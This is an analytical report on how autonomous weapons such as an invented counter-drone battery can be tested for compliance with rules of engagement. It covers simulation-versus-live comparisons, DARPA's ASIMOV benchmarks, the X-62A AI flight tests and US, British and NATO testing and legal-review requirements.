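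Sampling is still useful despite this objection. Six wrongful attacks in 150 realistic encounters are reason enough to reject the battery, without any assumption about the true mix. A good result is still valid for the mix that the testers flew. Sparrow and colleagues also accept that traditional testing works for simple automatic functions that depend on few inputs, such as anti-lock brakes. The battery's zone check is this kind of function because it depends only on two positions and a distance, but its camera classifier is not.

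Testers can reduce the uncertainty by comparing their test encounters with the place where the weapon will operate. The Department of Defense suggests in its manual that they measure what share of the combinations of features found there also occur in the test data. Suppose a month of sensor recordings at the depot contains 400 different pairs of conditions, such as fog with a helicopter, and the test encounters include 340 of them. Coverage is 85%, and the other 60 pairs are obvious ones to test next. However, recordings from a peaceful month will not include the conditions of a battle.

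Sparrow and colleagues propose building an assurance argument, which explains why all the available evidence together supports confidence in the system, rather than relying on any one kind of evidence. As a precedent, they cite explosive munitions, which armed forces put into service after analysis has shown that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million, or one in ten million. By the formula above, testing the one-in-a-million claim would take about three million trials without an accident.

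The precedent is a better reason to use the method than to trust a neural network. Engineers can calculate such small probabilities for a munition because they understand its chemistry and mechanical parts, and can combine the failure rates of its separate safety devices. The Department of Defense notes that there may be no physical model that can predict a learned component's outputs. For the battery, the approach used for explosives would suit the zone check and the launch circuit much better than it would suit the classifier.

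An assurance argument for the battery might combine the following evidence, all of it invented.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 299 live encounters with no prohibited engagement | A rate below 1% in the mix flown | Traffic in a battle may differ |
| A check of the zone software at every point along the boundary | No launches at targets outside the zone | The radar may report the wrong position |
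| A directed search that found no new faults in its last 5,000 runs | Few easily found faults remain | The search varied only the listed conditions |
| Internal records showing that the battery applied the right rules | It held fire for the right reason | The classifier's own reasons stay hidden |

Each kind of evidence covers some of what the others miss, but four weak pieces of evidence do not make a strong case if they share a gap. None of the evidence in the table shows how the battery would respond to a type of aircraft that the testers never considered. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that testers need less evidence if the system has validated guard software that blocks forbidden actions. That is reasonable for launches outside the zone, but a guard that relies on the classifier's label would still let the battery attack an ambulance mislabelled as hostile.

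*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identifies the reasoning that connects test results to behaviour in service as the main weakness of such cases. It covers AI agents in command systems and excludes conventional classifiers, so it applies to the battery only by analogy, though its remedy still fits. Broad claims about a whole system are hard to support, but narrower ones may be possible, provided that someone is responsible for the remaining uncertainty and the evidence has an expiry condition.

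An affordable test might support a claim such as "Under weapons tight, by day, without snow, at this depot and against the aircraft types listed, version 4.2 attacks in fewer than 1% of encounters in which the rules forbid it." No affordable test could support the broader claim that the battery obeys its rules of engagement. The test would no longer support even the narrower claim once the manufacturer changed the software, a new type of aircraft began using the air route, or the enemy was found to have changed tactics.

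## What can simulation show, and how is it checked?

Live encounters are slow to collect. In 2026 an AI program flew a US Air Force research jet, the X-62A, through 27 practice intercepts of another aircraft in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). At that rate, testers would need about 89 flights to collect the 299 encounters that support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. They would need about 16,000 flights to make the same claim for each of the 180 combinations of conditions in the battery's test plan. Testers can collect encounters faster with a ground battery than with a jet, but they can't make it snow, and it would be unsafe to fly an air ambulance towards a battery loaded with live missiles.

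A simulation can run thousands of encounters overnight, but its results apply to the real weapon only if the weapon behaves the same way in the simulation as in the field. Testers need live encounters to check this.

### Live, virtual and constructive testing

In a live test, real people use real equipment, though the missiles may be simulated. In a virtual test, real people use simulated equipment. In a constructive test, the computer simulates the people as well.

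| Kind of test | Example for the battery | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | A light aircraft flies past the real radar and camera | Measuring how well the sensors and classifier work | Few encounters, and none that would endanger people |
| Virtual | Real operators handle a simulated raid | Measuring how people respond to referrals | Operators know that nobody can die |
| Constructive | The battery's software meets 50,000 simulated aircraft | Checking many combinations of rules and conditions | Results depend entirely on the simulated world |

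Testers can also mix real and simulated objects in one test. In Have Remy, a 2025 Air Force project described in the magazine Aerospace America, a real jet dodged simulated missiles. The battery's testers could add 20 simulated drones to the operator's screen while the radar tracks one real aircraft.

How realistic a simulation must be depends on which part of the weapon it tests. To test how the battery applies the rules, testers can give its real software ready-made tracks and labels, because the zone check works the same way whether a position came from the radar or from a file. To test the classifier, they need simulated radar echoes and camera images, which are much harder to produce accurately. Shaya's radar experiments showed that a classifier may rely on the ground around a vehicle, so a simulator that models vehicles perfectly but the ground poorly could still give misleading scores.

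A simulation also leaves out any rule that nobody has programmed into it. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The programs in that contest had not yet learned to follow combat training rules or weapons engagement zones, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The early simulations also had no rule against overloading the airframe, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports, and engineers added one before the first live flights. The victory therefore doesn't show that the program could have won while obeying these rules.

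### Matching live and simulated encounters

An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it "critical" to fly AI programs after training them in simulation, to check the difference between the two. For the battery, testers could do this as follows:

1. They run live encounters and record every aircraft's path, the weather, the light and the sensor data.
2. They rebuild each encounter in the simulator from the recorded paths and conditions, and run the same version of the battery's software.
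3. They compare each pair of encounters, including the labels, the classifier's scores, the battery's actions and the time it took.
4. They estimate the gap between live and simulated results, and how uncertain that estimate is.
5. They limit their claims to the conditions in which the results matched.

Testers should repeat some live flights to learn how much the results normally vary. They should also keep some live encounters hidden from the engineers who adjust the simulator, as with the classifier's independent test set.

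### An invented comparison

Suppose light aircraft make 300 flights past the battery, and the testers recreate all 300 in the simulator. Every time the classifier labels one of these aircraft hostile, that is a false alarm.

| | Simulated: not hostile | Simulated: hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Live: not hostile** | 287 | 1 |
| **Live: hostile** | 10 | 2 |

The false alarm rate is 12 in 300, or 4%, in the live flights, but only 3 in 300, or 1%, in the simulation. The gap depends on the encounters where the two disagree:

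gap = (10 − 1) ÷ 300 = 3 percentage points

The 95% interval for the gap between the simulated and live false-alarm rates runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Running more simulations would not close the gap. If the testers simulated 100,000 light aircraft and got 1,000 false alarms, they could put the simulated rate between 0.94% and 1.06%, but that would still be about a quarter of the live rate.

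To find the cause, the testers sort the encounters by the position of the sun.

| Light | Matched encounters | False alarms, live | False alarms, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun low and in front of the camera | 60 | 9 (15%) | 0 |
| All other conditions | 240 | 3 (1.25%) | 3 (1.25%) |

The simulator draws the sun but not its glare in the lens, and it produced no false alarms in low sun. The live false-alarm rate was four times the simulated rate overall, but multiplying every simulated rate by four would greatly overstate the false alarms in ordinary light and still predict none in low sun.

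Comparing the classifier's scores in live flights and in simulation could have revealed the problem sooner. Suppose the classifier labels an aircraft hostile if its score exceeds 0.90, and in low sun the light aircraft averaged 0.70 in live flights but 0.40 in the simulation. That difference would be visible after a dozen flights, even if the classifier had labelled every aircraft correctly.

The agreement in ordinary light is encouraging but rough, because three false alarms in 240 live flights are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 3.6%. For now, the testers can use the simulator to study light aircraft in ordinary light. They can't use it for low sun, or for snow or air ambulances, which they haven't matched with live flights. Once the engineers have added glare to the simulator, the testers need new flights in low sun to check the change.

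### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, is trying to use simulation to measure how ethically an autonomous weapon behaves. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for ways to measure both the ethical difficulty of a mission and the readiness of an autonomous system to carry it out. The values in the title include the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and the commander's intent. ASIMOV develops only benchmarks, not weapons or the software that controls them.

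In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven teams, led by CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Some have described their plans:

- CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts, according to Oxford (2025), in *DARPA's ASIMOV seeks to develop Ethical Standards for Autonomous Systems*.
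- Kitware (2024) has a $3.9 million contract to measure how well a system's behaviour matches military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent.
- Saab plans to make scenarios more stressful step by step.
- The Australian team, which includes researchers from Arizona State University, calls its project "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to UNSW.

Duality AI (2025), a simulation company, is working with both CoVar and Kitware.

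Each team must build software that generates scenarios with synthetic camera, infrared, laser and radar data. The scenarios become harder as the software adds targets, reduces communications, introduces deception or changes the rules of engagement. A team could run the kind of paired test described earlier by changing only the rules. The second phase adds harder cases, such as enemies who pretend to be civilians.

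The benchmarks also need "test ports", where testers can read what the weapon sensed and how it reasoned. DARPA accepts that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors detect. It says ASIMOV studies how weapons reason about an attack, not how well they recognise objects, and may collect field data in the second phase to calibrate the simulations. This is a sensible division of work, but it means a good score would not rule out classification errors.

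DARPA set targets for the benchmarks themselves:

| Measure | Meaning | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can measure | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct readiness level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far the team can reduce the number of inputs without losing much coverage | None | Not yet set |

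The definition of repeatability lets a benchmark score well even if it assigns the wrong levels. In DARPA's worked example, 30 of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score, so repeatability is 60%. A benchmark that gave every weapon the same level would score 100% by this method. Counting correct levels instead would require someone to know the correct level, which is the oracle problem again.

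The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said when the contracts were announced that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". In January 2026 the programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, listed no results. In May, *REBAR* (2026), short for "Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness", presented a DARPA-funded benchmark that computes readiness levels. Its authors include people from Kitware and Duality AI. To show that the levels mean something, researchers would still have to check whether systems with higher levels break fewer rules in live tests.

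### Readiness levels and the convoy

Engineers have long used technology readiness levels to describe how mature an invention is. DARPA wants similar "autonomy readiness levels" for ethical conduct. Arkin, Wagner, Skinner and Hoffman, two of whom work for Lockheed Martin, propose a way to calculate them. Their paper describes a method under development and reports no test results.

Their example is the drone described earlier, which finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The method works like this:

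1. The testers write a general description of the mission, an attack from the air on targets on the ground, and list what can vary.
2. They turn it into a specific case, such as this convoy.
3. They score the ethical difficulty of this case.
4. They score the drone's ethical capability from its specifications, its design and the records of earlier testing.
5. A generator produces many variants of the case. In one, for instance, the taxi might be full of people, and in another, smoke might hide the hospital.
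6. The drone's software runs through each variant in simulation. The testers score its ethical activity, meaning what it did, using data from the test ports.
7. They combine the scores for difficulty, capability and activity into readiness levels.

The difficulty and capability scores are fixed before the simulation starts. Only the activity score depends on how the drone behaves.

An "ethics knowledge graph" connects the evidence to the result. Its top claim is that the weapon acts ethically, which nobody can test directly. Below it are five claims, one for each of the Pentagon's principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The testers keep dividing each claim into smaller ones until they reach something they can observe. For the convoy, "responsible" might lead to "takes care near protected buildings", then to "detects the hospital before choosing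 where to release the bomb". The evidence for that last claim would be the share of variants in which the drone's records show that it detected the hospital first. A commander who doubts a readiness level could trace it down to the evidence, which an unexplained score would not allow.

The weapon gets a separate level for each principle, written as a number and sometimes a letter. For "responsible", 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 that it meets the minimum legal standard, as defined by a military lawyer. Higher numbers are percentage improvements over that minimum. The letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. An A, for example, means that the weapon acts deliberately to reduce civilian harm, even if it or the mission suffers somewhat.

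The paper gives no formula for combining the three scores, so a high score for paperwork (capability) might offset a low score for behaviour (activity). It also doesn't define what a 20% improvement in legality would be.

The bigger difficulty for a test against rules of engagement is that the number measures compliance with the law. If the mission's rules forbade any attack within 500 metres of a hospital but the law allowed this one, a drone that bombed the convoy might get a level of 1 or higher despite disobeying its orders. Arkin and colleagues intend the graph to include rules of engagement as well as law, but testers would still need to report prohibited engagements separately for each set of rules.

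### The X-62A dogfights

The best-known live evidence that an AI-controlled aircraft can follow rules comes from the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly while pilots on board stay ready to take over. In December 2022, four development teams flew their AI programs on it, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, without giving their size. Shield AI, one of the four developers, acknowledges in *Autonomy for the World* that simulation and flight did not match exactly, and that pilots found its program too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot.

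In September 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first of their kind. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 took place before the dogfights began.

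The Debrief reports that James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, said the AI programs committed "no violations of the training rules" in the campaign. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* repeats the claim and concludes that the AI flew as safely as a human pilot. The claim doesn't establish that. Even if it covers all 21 flights, a clean record of that length shows only that fewer than about 13% of flights would include a violation. Even that estimate is generous, because the teams flew several AI programs and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign.

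Officials also refused to say who won the dogfights, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said a few months earlier that the AI "wins routinely", but gave no figures and did not make clear which tests he meant. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the AI obeyed the rules while fighting hard or only by flying cautiously.

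Some of the rules covered weapons use. DefenseScoop quotes an official summary that lists weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire" alongside collision avoidance. But the X-62A faced one known opponent at a time. The AI never had to hold fire on an unidentified aircraft or tell an airliner from an enemy, so the dogfights didn't test the decisions that differ between weapons tight and weapons free.

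### Flight and weapons tests since 2025

In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed what the X-62A still lacked: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air combat. Later tests have addressed some of these gaps.

In Have Remy, Lockheed Martin trained dozens of AI programs to dodge missiles in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five went on to about six live flights in autumn 2025. The aircraft mostly did what the team expected, but once, to turn left, the AI banked right and pushed the nose down, so that the crew floated in their seats. Participants told Aerospace America that the skills had transferred from simulation to flight. This finding is useful, but it is the participants' own judgement rather than a measurement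 of the gap between simulation and flight. Dodging a missile also involves no decision about whether to attack.

The test pilot school connected the AI to a real infrared sensor in April 2026, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In August, Lockheed Martin announced 27 intercepts that used the same type of sensor. *AI Agent Flies Fighter Jet Using On-Board Sensors*, which reproduces the company's announcement, reports that the AI followed a real T-38 training jet and flew into position to intercept it. This was progress because errors in the sensor data could now affect the AI's behaviour. But the announcement gives no error rates, and the AI did not have to decide whether the T-38 was a lawful target.

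A second project that April came closer to testing whether a system follows its rules. It tried out safety rules meant to stop autonomous vehicles from exceeding limits set by their users, according to a U.S. Air Force photo caption. The caption doesn't give the result.

The weapons tests have involved a different kind of aircraft, the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside fighters. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an inert missile in July 2026 at a target that existed only as data. General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired from an internal weapons bay in November, also at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Rogoway (2026) notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that Turkey and Australia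 have carried out similar firings.

None of this shows that an aircraft can apply rules of engagement by itself. The announcement of the July test, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. It also quotes a general saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The test therefore concerned what happens after a person has decided to fire. It gave the Air Force live data for checking its digital models, but the announcement gives no figures on how closely the models matched the data.

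### Flight-safety rules and rules for using force

Engineers can often write a flight-safety rule as an exact formula. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that does this with control barrier functions. In the simplest case, engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. The software then enforces:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

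Here α is a constant that sets how quickly the aircraft may approach the limit. For a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet, h is the height above 5,000 feet. If α is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second at 6,000 feet, but only 10 feet per second at 5,100 feet. The permitted descent rate falls to zero at the limit, so the aircraft never crosses it if its sensors and controls work as the formula assumes.

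In September 2024 a human pilot flew the X-62A with this software and deliberately pushed against its limits. The software passed all 14 test points. The flights checked that the real aircraft behaves as assumed in the mathematics that predicts this result. Without that mathematics, 14 successes would be weak evidence.

Some rules of engagement are equally exact, but others are not. The numbers in this table are invented.

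| Rule | What the software must know | How testers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above 5,000 feet | Altitude | Compare with an independent altitude record |
| Stay 500 feet from other aircraft | Two positions | Compare with position loggers |
| Attack only within 10 km of the depot | Two positions | Compare with position loggers |
| Attack only aircraft positively identified as hostile | What the aircraft is, and how strong the evidence is | Compare with ground truth and a standard of certainty that people have set |
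| Attack an aircraft that shows hostile intent | What its pilot means to do | Use a panel's judgement, since no instrument measures intent |

Peacetime training also removes most of the uncertainty that makes the last two rules hard. The pilots know who is flying, the range is closed to other traffic, and anyone can stop the exercise if something looks wrong. A clean record under those conditions is encouraging evidence that an AI can keep its distance from another aircraft and stay within a marked area, but much weaker evidence that it would hold fire when an unknown aircraft approached without answering the radio.

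## What testing do governments require before deployment?

American, British and NATO policies all call for testing before an autonomous weapon enters service, but none limits how often the weapon may attack the wrong target. The American rules are the most useful to study because they list what the tests must show, who reviews the results and when testing must start again.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

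In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires verification, validation and realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will do the following:

- work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes practical countermeasures
- complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise end the attack or ask the operator before continuing
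- be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do

Testers can fairly easily turn the second requirement into encounters for the invented battery. Suppose a drone turns towards the town when the interceptor is already in the air. The commander doesn't want debris to fall on the houses, so the battery must either divert the interceptor or prompt the operator for a decision. With four seconds of flight left, only diverting it is practical. Testers could stage this on an empty range by marking an area of bare ground as the town in the software.

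Testing against an adaptive enemy is harder. If the target drones fly the same routes every day, even many flights reveal little about how the battery would perform against an enemy that adapts. Testing against a team that keeps changing its tactics to get past the battery, as Porter and colleagues' work suggests, would come much closer to what the directive describes.

Testers must also analyse unexpected behaviour that emerges from the whole system, test its resistance to cyberattack, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Project Maven's need for retraining in Ukraine shows why speed matters. But each retraining also requires new tests, so retraining a classifier in two days helps little if retesting it takes three months.

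Before a weapon is fielded (made available for operational use), the directive requires officials to verify that demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its displays, its doctrine and its training allow operators to follow the rules of engagement "that are applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". Demonstrations under a single set of rules would rarely satisfy this, because a commander can reasonably expect to need more than one. The condition concerns what people can do with the weapon, so a programme might try to meet it by showing that operators can stop attacks in time, without measuring how many prohibited engagements the software attempts under hold, tight and free.

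### No numerical limit

The directive contains no maximum error rate, minimum number of encounters or required level of statistical confidence. It refers instead to "sufficient confidence", "acceptable levels" of risk and a standard of testing that matches the consequences of an unintended engagement. But it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the department evidently expected someone to set numbers.

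A single numerical threshold could hardly suit every weapon the directive covers, from ship-based missile interceptors to devices that only jam electronics. Without one, however, two officials can both follow the directive and reach opposite conclusions from the same results. If the battery completed 299 encounters without a prohibited engagement, one official might accept a rate below 1%, while another might want a rate below 0.1% and ask for 2,995 encounters.

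The directive tries to minimise "unintended engagements", which also differ from prohibited ones. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. If the battery, under weapons tight, fires at an unidentified aircraft that turns out to be an enemy drone, it has broken its rules. But the commander did intend enemy drones to be targets, so a tester could plausibly not count the shot as an unintended engagement. Testers could avoid this gap by reporting both unintended and prohibited engagements.

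### Retesting after changes

After a weapon's initial operational test, any changes must go through verification and testing to make sure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The Pentagon wants testers to use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, and requires them to look for new "operating states". Each new state gets its own tests if the Pentagon's operational test office orders them, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

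Suppose the battery's manufacturer adds a training mode, in which the battery tracks aircraft but cannot fire. When the battery leaves this mode, the software might return to weapons free even though the commander has since ordered weapons tight. Tests of the training mode alone would not reveal this fault. A similar change of state, from standby to ready, led a Patriot to shoot down the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003.

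A weapon may need more tests even if its software hasn't changed. The service that owns it must watch for changes in the operational environment as well as in the design. For example, if a hospital near the depot opened a helicopter pad, the battery would encounter many more air ambulances than it did in testing.

### Senior review and its exceptions

Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, twice.

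| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must approve** | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| **Test evidence** | Plans for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action | An assessment of performance under those conditions, and a demonstration that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
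| **Legal review** | Preliminary | Complete |
| **Risk to non-targets** | The design and planned use must account for it | Training and doctrine must let operators use the weapon lawfully and with care |
| **Monitoring** | Not required yet | A way to notice changes in the environment, the data and how troops use the weapon |

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Retraining the classifier on a thousand new photographs might barely change the battery's behaviour or might make it attack a different kind of aircraft, and officials would need test results to tell which.

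The battery probably wouldn't need senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied installation against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment. Shooting down drones that dive at a depot where soldiers work fits that exemption. The exemption fits less well when a light aircraft strays into the zone under weapons free, since the aircraft has a pilot and may not be attacking anything. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, but the three officials don't have to examine the results.

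The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only the review requirements, not the separate section on testing, so a waived weapon must formally still be tested. But the waiver bypasses the officials whose job is to reject a weapon with weak results, at a time when everyone involved is in a hurry.

### The operational test office

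The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programmes that develop weapons. The director oversees standards for realistic testing, judges whether weapons under the office's oversight meet them, approves test plans for major programmes and sets standards for collecting data after fielding.

DoD Manual 5000.101, the office's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives instructions for carrying out these duties and supplies much of the method that the directive leaves out. It excludes reinforcement learning, which was used to train some of the most advanced military autonomy, including the AI programs that flew the X-62A.

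In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run most operational tests themselves, but fewer independent people can now question a test plan or notice that a contractor's test set overlaps with its training set. Checking a learned classifier takes more of this work than checking a conventional fuse.

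### The overdue revision

According to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026), President Trump directed the military and national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. His memorandum set the 90-day deadline, discussed by Just Security, for updating the Pentagon's policy. That deadline passed around the beginning of September, but no revised directive seems to have become public by early December, so outsiders still have only the 2023 text.

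The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, even if the public isn't told. The act for fiscal 2025 requires reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

A revision could alter the tests without changing the section on testing. For example, a wider exemption for supervised defensive weapons would mean that fewer programmes had to show their results to senior officials. Under a narrower definition of an autonomous weapon, some developers could skip the senior review by calling their weapons semi-autonomous.

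### New targeting doctrine

The Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the document as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document contrasts these with current systems, in which a human initiates actions, and adds that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A system in which AI initiated attacks with human monitoring would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and would need the same tests as the battery.

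The passages come from a new chapter about the future, so they don't authorise any particular weapon or relax any test. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That is hard to reconcile with the Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official didn't count such older software as AI. The distinction between older software and AI is of little use to a tester, because a battery with hand-written rules can shoot down the wrong aircraft as easily as one with a neural network.

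### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 contains the rules that apply most directly to a weapon like the invented battery. It deals with interim approvals, ten-day legal reviews and the reuse of test results, and it covers counter-drone weapons whether or not they are autonomous.

Reusing results is sensible if the software and the conditions are the same. If the Army has already flown 300 light aircraft past version 4.2 of the battery in clear weather, the Air Force would learn little by repeating the flights. But the Army's results would be no guide to version 4.3, and little guide to how the battery would perform at a base beside a busy airport. Anyone reusing the results therefore needs the full test records, not just confirmation that the battery passed.

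Ten days is also short compared with the time testing takes. At the 40 encounters a day assumed earlier, testers could complete 400 in ten days. That is enough to support a claim that the battery's overall rate of prohibited engagements is below 1%. Making the claim separately for hold, tight and free would take 897 encounters, more than twice as many. A ten-day legal review therefore works only if the evidence exists before the review begins. If it doesn't, the lawyers can refuse approval, approve a narrower use or accept the manufacturer's word.

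In November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated the 5th. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrections mainly concern which lawyers handle the paperwork. The first version gave a role to a deputy general counsel attached to the Pentagon's new drone programmes. In the corrected version, completed legal reviews go to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the defence against drones. The correction also deleted a line about the deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a fielding review, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

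Another provision may affect testing more. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. This has a reasonable purpose, because drones have been flying over American bases and a weapon awaiting approval can't protect them. But an official who delayed approval for another month of trials would apparently have to report it, and Vincent describes no matching report for premature approvals. If there is none, officials have a reason to approve weapons early.

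### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who buy and use these weapons. In the summer of 2026 Hegseth ordered a new post, a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets the timetable for the command. Officials are to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind requires legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memorandum.

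The planners want the command to have "service-like authorities", including some power over acquisition. Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the department, so it would cover the new command. But the directive assigns detailed testing duties to the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defense agencies and field activities. The revised version will need to specify who tests a weapon that Autonomous Warfare Command buys for itself. The command's approved mission is to build uncrewed weapons quickly and cheaply, so it would have an obvious reason to be lenient if it also judged the weapons' test results.

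### Legal reviews of new weapons

For most countries, the main legal duty to examine a weapon before using it comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol, but the United States and Türkiye are not. The United States has its own policy of reviewing weapons, and the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires a review whenever the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

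Article 36 doesn't require states to carry out any particular tests. Reviewers can learn most of what they need to know about a rifle from a description of the weapon and its ammunition. They need test results for an autonomous weapon, because whether troops can use it lawfully may depend on how its software behaves.

| Question for the reviewers | Useful evidence about the battery |
|---|---|
| Can troops direct it at lawful targets? | How often it attacks each kind of friendly and civil aircraft |
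| Can they limit its effects? | Where debris fell, and whether the battery stopped firing at the edge of its zone |
| Is it lawful in some conditions but not in others? | Separate results for range, weather, light and control status, and a list of what nobody tested |
| Does an earlier review still apply? | The software version, its training data and a comparison with the version that the lawyers approved |

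The words "some or all circumstances" mean that reviewers can approve a weapon for some uses and forbid others. They might approve the battery for use by day but forbid it in snow, where nobody has tested it. Mexico's delegate made a related point at the UN talks in September 2026, saying that legal reviews help identify in advance the conditions needed for an autonomous weapon to comply with the law, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations.

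Passing a legal review is not evidence that a weapon will follow its rules of engagement. Reviewers consider the weapon's expected use, often years before a commander writes the rules for a particular mission. A battery that ignored a weapons hold order but attacked only enemy drones might still pass. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom check how much test evidence the reviewers saw.

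### Britain, NATO and Australia

The main British policy is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), on dependable AI in defence. It applies to military AI of every kind, from office software to weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, assess ethical risks, and verify and validate systems throughout their lives. It covers more kinds of system than the American directive but is less specific about weapons, and it has no equivalent of the directive's requirement to end an attack that can't stay within its limits. It sets no general error limit either.

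Britain is stricter about which weapons it will use. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Testers can't assess a weapon against that standard until someone defines it. One operator watching the hypothetical battery might be enough on a quiet night with two referrals, but not during a raid with thirty in five minutes. Trials that measure how many referrals operators can answer in time would help the ministry decide what counts as appropriate.

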